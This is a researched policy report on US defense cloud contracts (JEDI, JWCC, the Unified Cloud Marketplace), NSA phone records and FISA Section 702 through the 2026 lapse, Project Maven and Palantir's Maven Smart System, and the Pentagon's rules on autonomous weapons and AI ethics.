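JEDI's replacement is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, or JWCC. In July 2021 the Pentagon said its research showed that only Microsoft and Amazon could meet its needs, but it promised to talk to other companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI, Looks to New Cloud Contract*. In December 2022 it signed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Copp and O'Brien (2022) described the outcome as the military starting over.

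The four companies share a ceiling of $9 billion. The Pentagon committed no money at signing, according to RTTNews, and guaranteed each company only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*. Everything else depends on the orders that military offices place. Defense One's *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (2026) gives the money legally committed to each company by August 2026:

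| Company | Committed under JWCC | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $526.5 million | 61% |
| Microsoft | $221.0 million | 26% |
| Oracle | $76.9 million | 9% |
| Google | $35.9 million | 4% |

Amazon now has more than twice as much of this work as Microsoft, which beat it for JEDI twice. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reports a count from another database a month later that puts the total at about $1 billion and Amazon's share at 55 percent.

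Officials usually quote a much larger figure, the lifetime value of the orders, which includes later years that the Pentagon has not yet funded. By that measure JWCC had reached $2.7 billion in 2025, according to the trade publication MeriTalk (2025). In 2026 Jeff Marshall of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the contract, told MeriTalk that the total had reached just over $7.2 billion across 205 orders. The contract has therefore grown under Trump, although Biden's Pentagon awarded it.

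The Pentagon's four cloud suppliers do not compete for every order. DISA gave Amazon a $76 million order and Microsoft a $65 million order, both without competition, to move a Navy command's systems to the cloud. A smaller firm, G2 Ops, protested that these orders broke the rules of a small-business program and relied on flawed market research. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026) reported that GAO rejected both protests in February 2026. Each move to a supplier's cloud adds to the cost of switching, so a form of lock-in can return one order at a time. The Navy Department has tried to limit this through orders with all four companies, announced in June 2026. DVIDS (2026), the military's media service, lists better prices and less dependence on any one network among the benefits.

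The Pentagon also began planning JWCC's successor under Biden and has continued under Trump. In August 2024 DISA's director said early planning was under way and the agency wanted more vendors and faster contracts (Albon, 2024, *DISA eyes more vendors, faster contracts for joint cloud successor*). In 2026 the agency renamed the project the Unified Cloud Marketplace and split it into two contracts. Marshall said keeping a separate contract for the largest cloud companies let DISA avoid starting over on the existing plans.

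DISA opened bidding on that first contract on September 8, 2026, with a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. Any American company that runs clouds on the largest scale could bid (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). Offers were due on October 6, and Marshall expects to choose the winners between July and September 2027. The second contract, for smaller providers and software companies, should follow in 2027. Draft documents asked for AI tools at every classification level. The Pentagon has similarly spread its purchases of AI models across several companies through agreements made in 2026.

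The Pentagon's move to commercial cloud services has thus continued through three changes of president, each to the other party, since Congress asked for a strategy in 2011. Microsoft lost its exclusive position, and four companies, including Microsoft, can now compete for work that JEDI would have reserved for one. Amazon's lawsuit did more than the election to cause this change.

### The CIA made the same change without a cancellation

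The CIA chose a single cloud supplier before the Pentagon tried to. In 2013, under Obama, it gave Amazon a contract worth up to $600 million over ten years to run a cloud for the intelligence agencies. IBM, a losing bidder, protested, and GAO upheld part of the complaint. The CIA prepared to reopen the competition, but Amazon sued, and the Court of Federal Claims restored its award that October. Amazon kept the contract when Trump succeeded Obama in 2017.

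In November 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for the next stage, under a contract that could run for 15 years. Trump had lost the election that month but was still in office. The CIA had started planning the change well before the vote, and no court had ordered it.

The CIA gave up relying on one cloud company at about the same time, which lends some support to the Pentagon's claim that its needs had changed. It also suggests that JEDI's single-supplier arrangement might not have lasted its full ten years even without a lawsuit. But the CIA could wait, because it had been using Amazon's cloud since 2014 and could add suppliers without giving up a working service. The Pentagon had no such service under JEDI, and more than four years passed between its request for bids and the signing of JWCC.

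## Surveillance powers after 2001: phone records and Section 702

American surveillance powers rest mostly on statute, so they should be safer from a new government than the Pentagon's cloud contracts were. But several of them expire unless Congress votes to renew them.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts communications, began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. It also began collecting the calls and emails of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Both programs continued through changes of president, but the phone records program ended in 2015 and the NSA gave up its smaller replacement about three years later. The foreign collection was still running in late 2026, although the law behind it, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), had expired in June.

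### Phone records, 2001 to 2020

On October 4, 2001, George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect phone records without court orders. Companies sent the agency the two numbers on each call, the time and the length, but not the conversation. The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst would start with a number suspected of a link to terrorism, find every number in contact with it, then find those numbers' contacts, up to three steps from the first number. If everyone had 75 contacts, one starting number would lead to about 420,000 others.

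In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA was also wiretapping some international calls without warrants. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, leaked in 2013, one phone company then became uneasy about supplying call records on the president's authority alone and preferred to be compelled by a court. In May 2006 the government got an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret. The order relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all phone records were relevant because it could not know in advance which ones it would need, and the court agreed.

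The program now depended on Section 215, which Congress had to renew every few years. As a senator, Barack Obama had backed a bill to narrow the section, but as president he signed renewals in 2010 and 2011. Few Americans knew what it allowed until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order covering millions of Verizon customers.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, then examined the classified record. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three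 of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it, while the other two disagreed.

Obama proposed leaving the records with the phone companies. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never allowed bulk collection, and the section was due to expire on June 1. The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew it unchanged, but he lacked the votes, and the section lapsed for about two days. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. Bulk collection ended that November.

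Under the new law, the NSA could ask companies for the records of numbers within two steps of an approved target. It still collected 534 million records from 40 targets in 2017. In 2018 the agency announced that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and it deleted everything it had collected under the program since 2015. It stopped using the program by early 2019. The oversight board later found that the program had cost $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it lacked.

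Donald Trump's administration had asked Congress to keep the NSA's phone records authority, which the agency had stopped using, in case it wanted it again. Section 215 expired on March 15, 2020. The House had already voted to renew the rest of the section and drop the phone records program, and in May the Senate passed its own version 80 to 16. But Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser under another part of FISA, threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill. The expiry therefore also ended a power to obtain other business records, which majorities in both chambers had voted to keep.

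### Section 702 and its first three renewals

Section 702 grew out of the wiretapping that the New York Times had exposed. Congress first legalized a version of it in the Protect America Act of August 2007, which lasted about six months, and then passed the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes how Section 702 surveillance is authorized. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification describing how agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. The surveillance court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government can then direct American communications companies to help it target foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each person. The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration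 of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The collection also picks up Americans who communicate with those targets, and the FBI can search the results for an American's messages without a warrant. Most of the argument over renewal has been about those searches.

| Law | Signed by | House vote | Senate vote | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (original) | George W. Bush | 293–129 | 69–28 | End of 2012 |
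| 2012 renewal | Barack Obama | 301–118 | 73–23 | End of 2017 |
| 2018 renewal | Donald Trump | 256–164 | 65–34 | End of 2023 |
| 2024 renewal | Joe Biden | 273–147 | 60–34 | April 2026 |

The 2012 renewal changed only the expiration date. Snowden's leaks came six months later, so the 2018 renewal was the first that Congress debated with the program in public view. It required FBI agents to get a court order before reading an American's messages in certain criminal investigations unrelated to national security, but the rule was so narrow that it had little effect. It also required the NSA to notify Congress before it could resume collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice the agency had stopped in 2017.

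By 2024 the surveillance court had disclosed that the FBI had improperly searched Section 702 data more than 278,000 times, including for people arrested at protests. When Congress renewed the law that year, it required a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for information about Americans and banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It also let the government compel more kinds of companies to assist with surveillance. An amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' information failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. Republican leaders cut the renewal from five years to two to win over members of their party, some of whom wanted the next president to have a say.

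The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The new law can explain only part of the fall, because the FBI had begun tightening its own rules in 2021.

### The lapse of 2026

Trump told Republicans to "KILL FISA" in 2024. But in 2026 he asked for an 18-month renewal of the law, citing military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026). In April about 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to block that plan, according to PBS, and Congress agreed to a ten-day extension instead. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, with 42 Democrats in favor and 22 Republicans against (Bloomberg Government, *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries*, 2026). The Senate backed only a shorter extension, and the next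 day the two chambers moved the deadline to June 12.

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyal supporter, to lead the intelligence agencies. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 said they would not renew it while he was Trump's pick because they feared he would use the intelligence against political opponents (Michigan Public, 2026). On June 5, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later, the House rejected another short extension, 198 to 218 (Recording Law, *FISA Section 702 Lapses for the First Time After House Vote*, 2026).

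Pulte's selection explains at most part of the failure, since the longer renewals had already stalled in April. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. House support for renewal had also fallen, from about 72 percent of voting members in 2012 to 65 percent in 2024 and 55 percent in April 2026.

Section 702 expired on June 12, but collection continued. The surveillance court had approved new certifications on March 17, and the 2008 law keeps existing orders valid until they run out in March 2027. With no immediate loss of intelligence, Congress had little reason to hurry. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found no rush to act a month after the expiration.

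If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally have to seek a court order for each target and show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to cover the gap. Such an order would return part of the program to presidential authority, under which it began in 2001.

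The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew Section 702 before then because next year "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Republican senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legislators used the same method in December 2023 to extend the law by four months.

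Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long sought a warrant requirement, told Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that he had never felt so close to real reform. Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense bill (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). In mid-November negotiators had still not decided whether to include it. Both camps expect the new majority to change the terms of the power, and few in either want to end foreign collection.

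### Why only one kind of collection ended

The clearest difference between the two programs was their usefulness. In July 2014 the oversight board reported that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on Section 702, and that in about 30 cases the collection was the first source to identify an unknown terrorist or plot. The same five members had found at most one such case for phone records. They found Section 702 valuable and recommended changing it, not ending it.

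The board relied on cases that the agencies supplied, and it could not observe what investigators would have done without the collection. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported the government's more recent claim that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. That claim is weaker evidence because the figure measures how often the information appears, not how often it changed a decision.

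The phone records were also easier to do without than Section 702. The FBI could still ask a company for a particular suspect's records, which often gave it the same information. Without Section 702, agencies would need an individual order for each target, and many foreign targets might not meet the standard.

Snowden's leaks exposed both programs in the same week, so disclosure alone cannot explain why Congress ended only one. In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, credited the two programs together with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities. Disclosure made independent checking possible, and the board's separate reviews later showed that the phone records deserved little of that credit. Disclosure also hurt the phone program more because its records covered almost every American, whereas agencies could defend Section 702 as aimed at foreigners.

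Expiry dates mattered because they made a power lapse when legislators could not agree. Without a deadline in 2015, McConnell could have left Section 215 alone, and opponents would have needed to pass a repeal and get Obama to sign it. In 2020 and 2026, a power lapsed even though the House had voted to renew it in some form. A statute protects a program from a hostile president, but an expiry date exposes it to disputes that have little to do with its merits, such as the one over Pulte.

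Every president since 2008 has backed Section 702 in office, including three who had opposed such powers. Obama promised during the 2008 campaign to support a filibuster of any bill that protected phone companies from lawsuits, then voted for the FISA Amendments Act, which protected them. Joe Biden voted against the same act as a senator and signed its renewal in 2024. Trump complained about the law on Twitter on the morning of the House vote in January 2018, then endorsed the renewal about two hours later. Presidents receive the intelligence every day and would be blamed for an attack that it might have prevented, which probably explains much of the change. Trump risked less when he threatened to veto a surveillance bill in 2020, because the NSA had already stopped collecting phone records.

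### What the companies' refusals changed

Qwest, which provided local phone service in 14 western states, refused to hand over call records after September 11. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, objected that the NSA had no court order. USA Today reported in May 2006 that Qwest had asked the agency to go to the surveillance court and that the agency had declined. Qwest's refusal protected some of its own customers, at least for a time, but the program went ahead with records from other companies.

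Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by withholding classified contracts, but this has never been proved. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him in 2007.

The companies that cooperated faced about 40 lawsuits after the program became public. In 2008 the FISA Amendments Act required courts to dismiss such a case if the attorney general certified that the president had authorized the help and that the company had received written assurance that it was lawful. Obama had once opposed this immunity, but his Justice Department defended it, and a federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009. The immunity removed much of the legal advantage that Qwest had gained by refusing to cooperate, because its competitors no longer faced damages.

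In November 2007, Yahoo received orders under the Protect America Act to help the government monitor foreign users. It refused, arguing that the orders violated the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The surveillance court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008, and the government threatened to fine the company $250,000 a day. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August. The public did not learn which company had fought the case until 2013, so Yahoo gained little goodwill from customers before then.

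Its challenge strengthened the power it had opposed. The appeals court held that the government did not need a warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence collection. The Protect America Act expired while the case was under way, but the lower court ruled that orders issued under it were still binding. Congress then strengthened the clause that keeps old orders valid, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group. Because of that clause, companies still had to hand over data after June 2026. They can challenge an order in the surveillance court, but the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse to obey.

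The government has so far obtained AI companies' models by contract, so a company that bans mass surveillance, as Anthropic did, can keep its ban and lose the customer, whereas Yahoo had to comply or be fined. Qwest is the closer comparison, since the NSA asked for its records without legal compulsion and went ahead without them when Qwest refused. AI companies' position could become more like Yahoo's if Congress gave the government power to compel them too.

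Agencies also buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers, who sell it voluntarily. The groups opposing a renewal in the defense bill want Congress to stop these purchases too, because a warrant rule for Section 702 would not cover them.

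## Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, began in April 2017 as a small effort to find objects in drone video. It led to the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that Palantir supplies to the US military. The program has continued under Trump, Biden and Trump again. Google, its most prominent early supplier, left after its employees protested, and the government carried on with other companies, as it did when Qwest refused to hand over phone records.

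### How Maven finds a target

The Maven Smart System gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and other sources and shows it on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system is then used to find and strike targets. Computer vision software, which recognizes objects in images, draws a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An analyst checks the label and, if it is correct, passes the object on as a target. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. After a commander chooses one and orders the strike, the same screen shows the result.

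Staff used to copy detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the pace of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, so the reduction in staff may be smaller in combat.

People still order each strike, but they do less of the work leading up to it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described the change to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. When she visited Maven's users in 2023 and 2024, they counted six points in the process where a person took part. Software was replacing people at three of them, and at one a person now only supervised. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe approving the software's conclusions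 in quick succession.

Palantir later added large language models, which search documents, answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action. The first was Claude, which the Pentagon replaced in 2026.

### Google's part in the first two years

Robert Work, who was deputy defense secretary under Obama and stayed on for Trump's first months, founded Maven with a memorandum on April 26, 2017, reproduced as the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Maven's first task was to help analysts sort drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, and the team was to add its software to existing military programs in 90-day sprints. The team started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it day to day. According to a 2017 official account on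 the Department of War's website, its immediate focus was 38 classes of objects.

The first software reached American special operations troops in Somalia by the end of the year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that the troops found it useless and disconnected it. The software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. After a Maven contractor worked alongside the analysts, the software once detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Even so, Maven had spread to more than 60 sites by 2018.

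Cukor wanted Google to write the recognition software and build the display, which Manson calls a kind of Google Earth for war. Google signed in September 2017 as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The contract went through another company, ECS Federal, and barred press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that Google was to receive $15 million over 18 months from a deal worth $25 million to $30 million.

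Google's employees learned of the contract in March 2018. Thousands signed a petition against it, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Within a week, Google published its AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons, for other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

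### What leaving cost

Google completed its contract, so it gave up future work but little current income. In the leaked emails, a member of its sales team expected spending to reach $250 million a year. The Intercept read this as Google's own revenue, but it could also mean the whole program's budget. In that case, Google would have earned perhaps $125 million to $150 million a year if it had kept its 50 to 60 percent share of the first deal. The forecast was about right for the program as a whole. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* gives its funding as $221 million in fiscal year 2020, with a request for $250 million the next year.

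The Pentagon had also been speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud, which the sales team called "priceless". The team saw Maven as a route to the JEDI cloud contract, but Google withdrew from that competition four months after its decision on Maven.

The display turned out to be the greater loss. After Google decided to leave, Cukor called Palantir and asked to visit. Palantir's business was analyzing data and it did not want to make only an interface, but Cukor persuaded it. It then spent about six months building a pilot in competition with others, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Some people accused Cukor of favoring Palantir, which he denies, and Manson understands that no investigation upheld the charge. Palantir earned little from Maven at first. But its Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team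 said the project "brought Palantir back to life".

There is little sign that Google's exit delayed Maven for long. Google's software kept working in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and another company maintained it until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had told its staff the company replacing it would rent ordinary computing from Google Cloud. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in December 2018 that more than a dozen large defense firms had offered to take over. Microsoft and Amazon also continued to supply the project.

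One member of the Maven team blames Google for a harmful delay. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and he wrote on LinkedIn that they would have lived if Maven's software had reached drones sooner. The military did not use Maven in that strike, so nobody can check what the software would have shown. Any delay most likely came from the months the team spent replacing Google and then its successor.

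### From Ukraine to the war with Iran

Biden's administration kept Maven, and its largest test yet came with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The software had not learned to recognize tanks in snow. According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the 18th Airborne Corps and others supporting Ukraine gathered new satellite images and pressed Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the software overnight. By May, American officers were regularly sending the Ukrainians possible targets, which they called "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. On some days they sent 70, and the one-day record was 267.

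In 2022 the Biden administration divided the program. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, took over the computer vision models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Smart System's licenses. The agency's new director was skeptical of Maven but came to support it within a few years. Staff also carried over between governments. Cameron Stanley, who led Project Maven in the Pentagon under Biden, is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer under Trump.

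In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract with a ceiling of $480 million. The contract would bring the Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world (Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, under Trump, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

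The number of Maven users doubled during the war with Iran in 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave the latest figures at a conference covered by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Stanley said at the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That number is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't show how many of the strikes hit what the military thought it was hitting.

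| Date | President | Users | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Trump | Troops in Somalia | About $70 million spent |
| 2018 | Trump | More than 60 sites | $100 million added in April |
| May 2024 | Biden | Thousands expected | Ceiling of $480 million over five years |
| May 2025 | Trump | More than 20,000 | Ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 |
| January 2026 | Trump | About 50,000 | Same ceiling |
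| September 2026 | Trump | More than 100,000 | $2.3 billion requested for fiscal year 2027, shared with another system |

The sums measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The ceilings cover only Palantir's contract, and the 2027 request also includes money for the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles. The Pentagon keeps Maven's total budget classified.

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Palantir had said in 2024 that the part of Maven run by the imagery agency gained that status in 2023, so the order mainly affected the Smart System.

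The platform had therefore spread to every combatant command before it became a program of record, the status that usually protects a program. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and former naval officer, says Maven grew quickly because it had little structure and would have grown more slowly as a program of record. She thinks the new status is useful mainly as a signal to the armed services to take on training and maintenance.

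### Did the protest achieve anything?

Google set limits on its military work early, when Maven was small and its software worked badly, but the Pentagon still got the capability. Google never gave up military work entirely. In 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that the company was still exploring projects with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care. It won a place on the Pentagon's JWCC cloud contract in December 2022, while its pledge on weapons and surveillance was in force. In February 2025, two weeks after Trump returned to office, Google removed the pledge, and in 2026 it agreed to supply AI models for classified networks. On this reading, the protest had no lasting effect.

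The timing suggests that the change of government was a cause, but probably not the only one. Manson points to the war in Ukraine, which made military AI look more useful, and to the arrival of large language models, which several of Google's competitors were trying to sell to the Pentagon. Google's staff protests against military work had also died down.

The protest arguably kept Google from building AI for Maven for about six years after the contract ended. It also alarmed the Pentagon, which believed that the best AI engineers worked at companies like Google and that it could not order them to help. An internal memo in June 2018 warned that the department had to win "hearts and minds". The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel of technology executives and experts, to review the ethics of military AI, and the review led to the principles the Pentagon adopted in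 2020.

The dispute over Maven also halted a discussion inside the Trump administration, at least for a time, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Officials feared that military engineers were avoiding AI in their weapon designs, and had considered telling them more clearly that Pentagon policy allowed autonomous weapons.

These effects were limited. The Pentagon's ethics review was partly meant to improve its image, and Joshua Marcuse, who managed the review, did not expect it to change the policy on autonomous weapons. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said the military would go ahead even if it had to rely on less capable engineers. Google's refusal would have hurt the Pentagon more if Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had refused too.

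Its most lasting effect was on the choice of supplier. Palantir built the display that Cukor had wanted from Google and has remained the supplier ever since.

### Why Palantir has outlasted the models

Maven's AI has come from a series of companies. Google's software passed to a second firm, Microsoft and Amazon retrained models for Ukraine, and Claude was added and later removed. Palantir has supplied the platform throughout.

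In May 2026, Stanley told Congress that Maven's early team had correctly guessed that software could search video faster than people, but that analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Maven became useful when engineers sat with troops and built software around how they made decisions. That work is now part of the platform, and a better model does not replace it.

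A new integrator would also have to rebuild the platform's connections to the military's data. By 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

Each year the military gives up more of its alternatives to Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Army is adding it to its schools (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*), and the Marine Corps now requires units to file situation reports through an app inside it, according to DefenseScoop. Allies are also buying Maven. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Foreign sales protect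 Maven from cancellation less than they protect the F-35, because the price of software depends less on how many copies the company sells.

Palantir has also been willing to do the work. Google and Anthropic both lost their places in Maven after objecting to some military uses of their AI, but Palantir has made no such objection.

Palantir has not yet faced a hostile administration. Biden's administration inherited the platform when it was small and expanded it. The company's ties to Trump's administration could become a liability under a later president. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has pointed to the closeness between Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, and the vice president. The next president will take office in January 2029, in the last year of the current contract ceiling. By then the Smart System may have become the military's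 main command platform. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that this would lock Palantir in for a decade.

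## The government's own rules on military AI

The American government also limits its own use of military AI, through Pentagon policies, presidential orders and, less often, statute. A company worried about misuse might do better to support these limits than to write its own, if the government's limits last longer. The record is mixed. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons has survived three changes of president, while Biden's main order on AI lasted less than 15 months. Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted more than six and a half years.

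| Rule | Issued | Changes of president survived | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on autonomous weapons | 2012, revised 2023 | Three | Apparently in force, with an update overdue |
| Ethical principles for AI | February 2020 | Two | Still in place, unevenly followed |
| Executive order on AI | October 2023 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI | October 2024 | One | Rescinded June 2026 |
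| Order for "any lawful use" clauses | January 2026 | Not yet tested | In force |

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012, under Obama. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that month that the directive was meant to make unintended attacks caused by human error, faulty software or enemy hacking less likely.

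The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. American officials have long argued that commanders can exercise this judgment before the attack, so a commander who knows what a weapon will attack, where and for how long may meet the standard without seeing the individual target.

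The more concrete requirements in the Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, concern testing and approval. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missile attacks too fast for people to handle.

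Biden's Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, as its rules for old directives required. According to the official account, Garamone (2023), *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the core did not change, and the department revised the directive because of new technology, its own reorganization and a changed security environment. The new version set up a working group to help developers through the reviews and required AI in weapons to follow the 2020 ethical principles.

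It is hard to tell how much the directive has restrained anyone. The Pentagon would not comment on whether any particular weapon had gone through the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive's effect may have come mostly from caution among military engineers, which worried officials in Trump's first administration.

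On June 5, 2026, Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell in early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Democratic senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' control (Gallego, 2026). In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for a narrower revision because officials and experts still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon had announced no new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

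### The ethical principles of 2020

Mark Esper, Trump's defense secretary, adopted five principles for military AI in February 2020, after the review that followed Google's exit from Maven. People must remain responsible for what AI does and try to limit unintended bias. Staff must be able to trace how a system was built. Each system must have a defined use and be tested for it, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover all military AI, from payroll software to weapons.

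Biden's deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI in May 2021. Hegseth has been less enthusiastic, describing responsible AI in January 2026 as truthful AI that the military uses securely and within the law, but the guidelines have stayed in place. In October 2026 GAO found that the Pentagon did not always follow them closely. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons that see through camouflage and recognize targets (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Because officials could follow the guidelines loosely, few had reason to oppose them.

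### Biden's order and memorandum

Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department on their largest models and told civilian agencies to manage the risks of the AI they used. It exempted military and intelligence systems from most of those rules and asked officials to write a separate memorandum for them. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and that week told officials to undo measures taken under it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this as an instruction to end his predecessor's regulation of advanced AI models.

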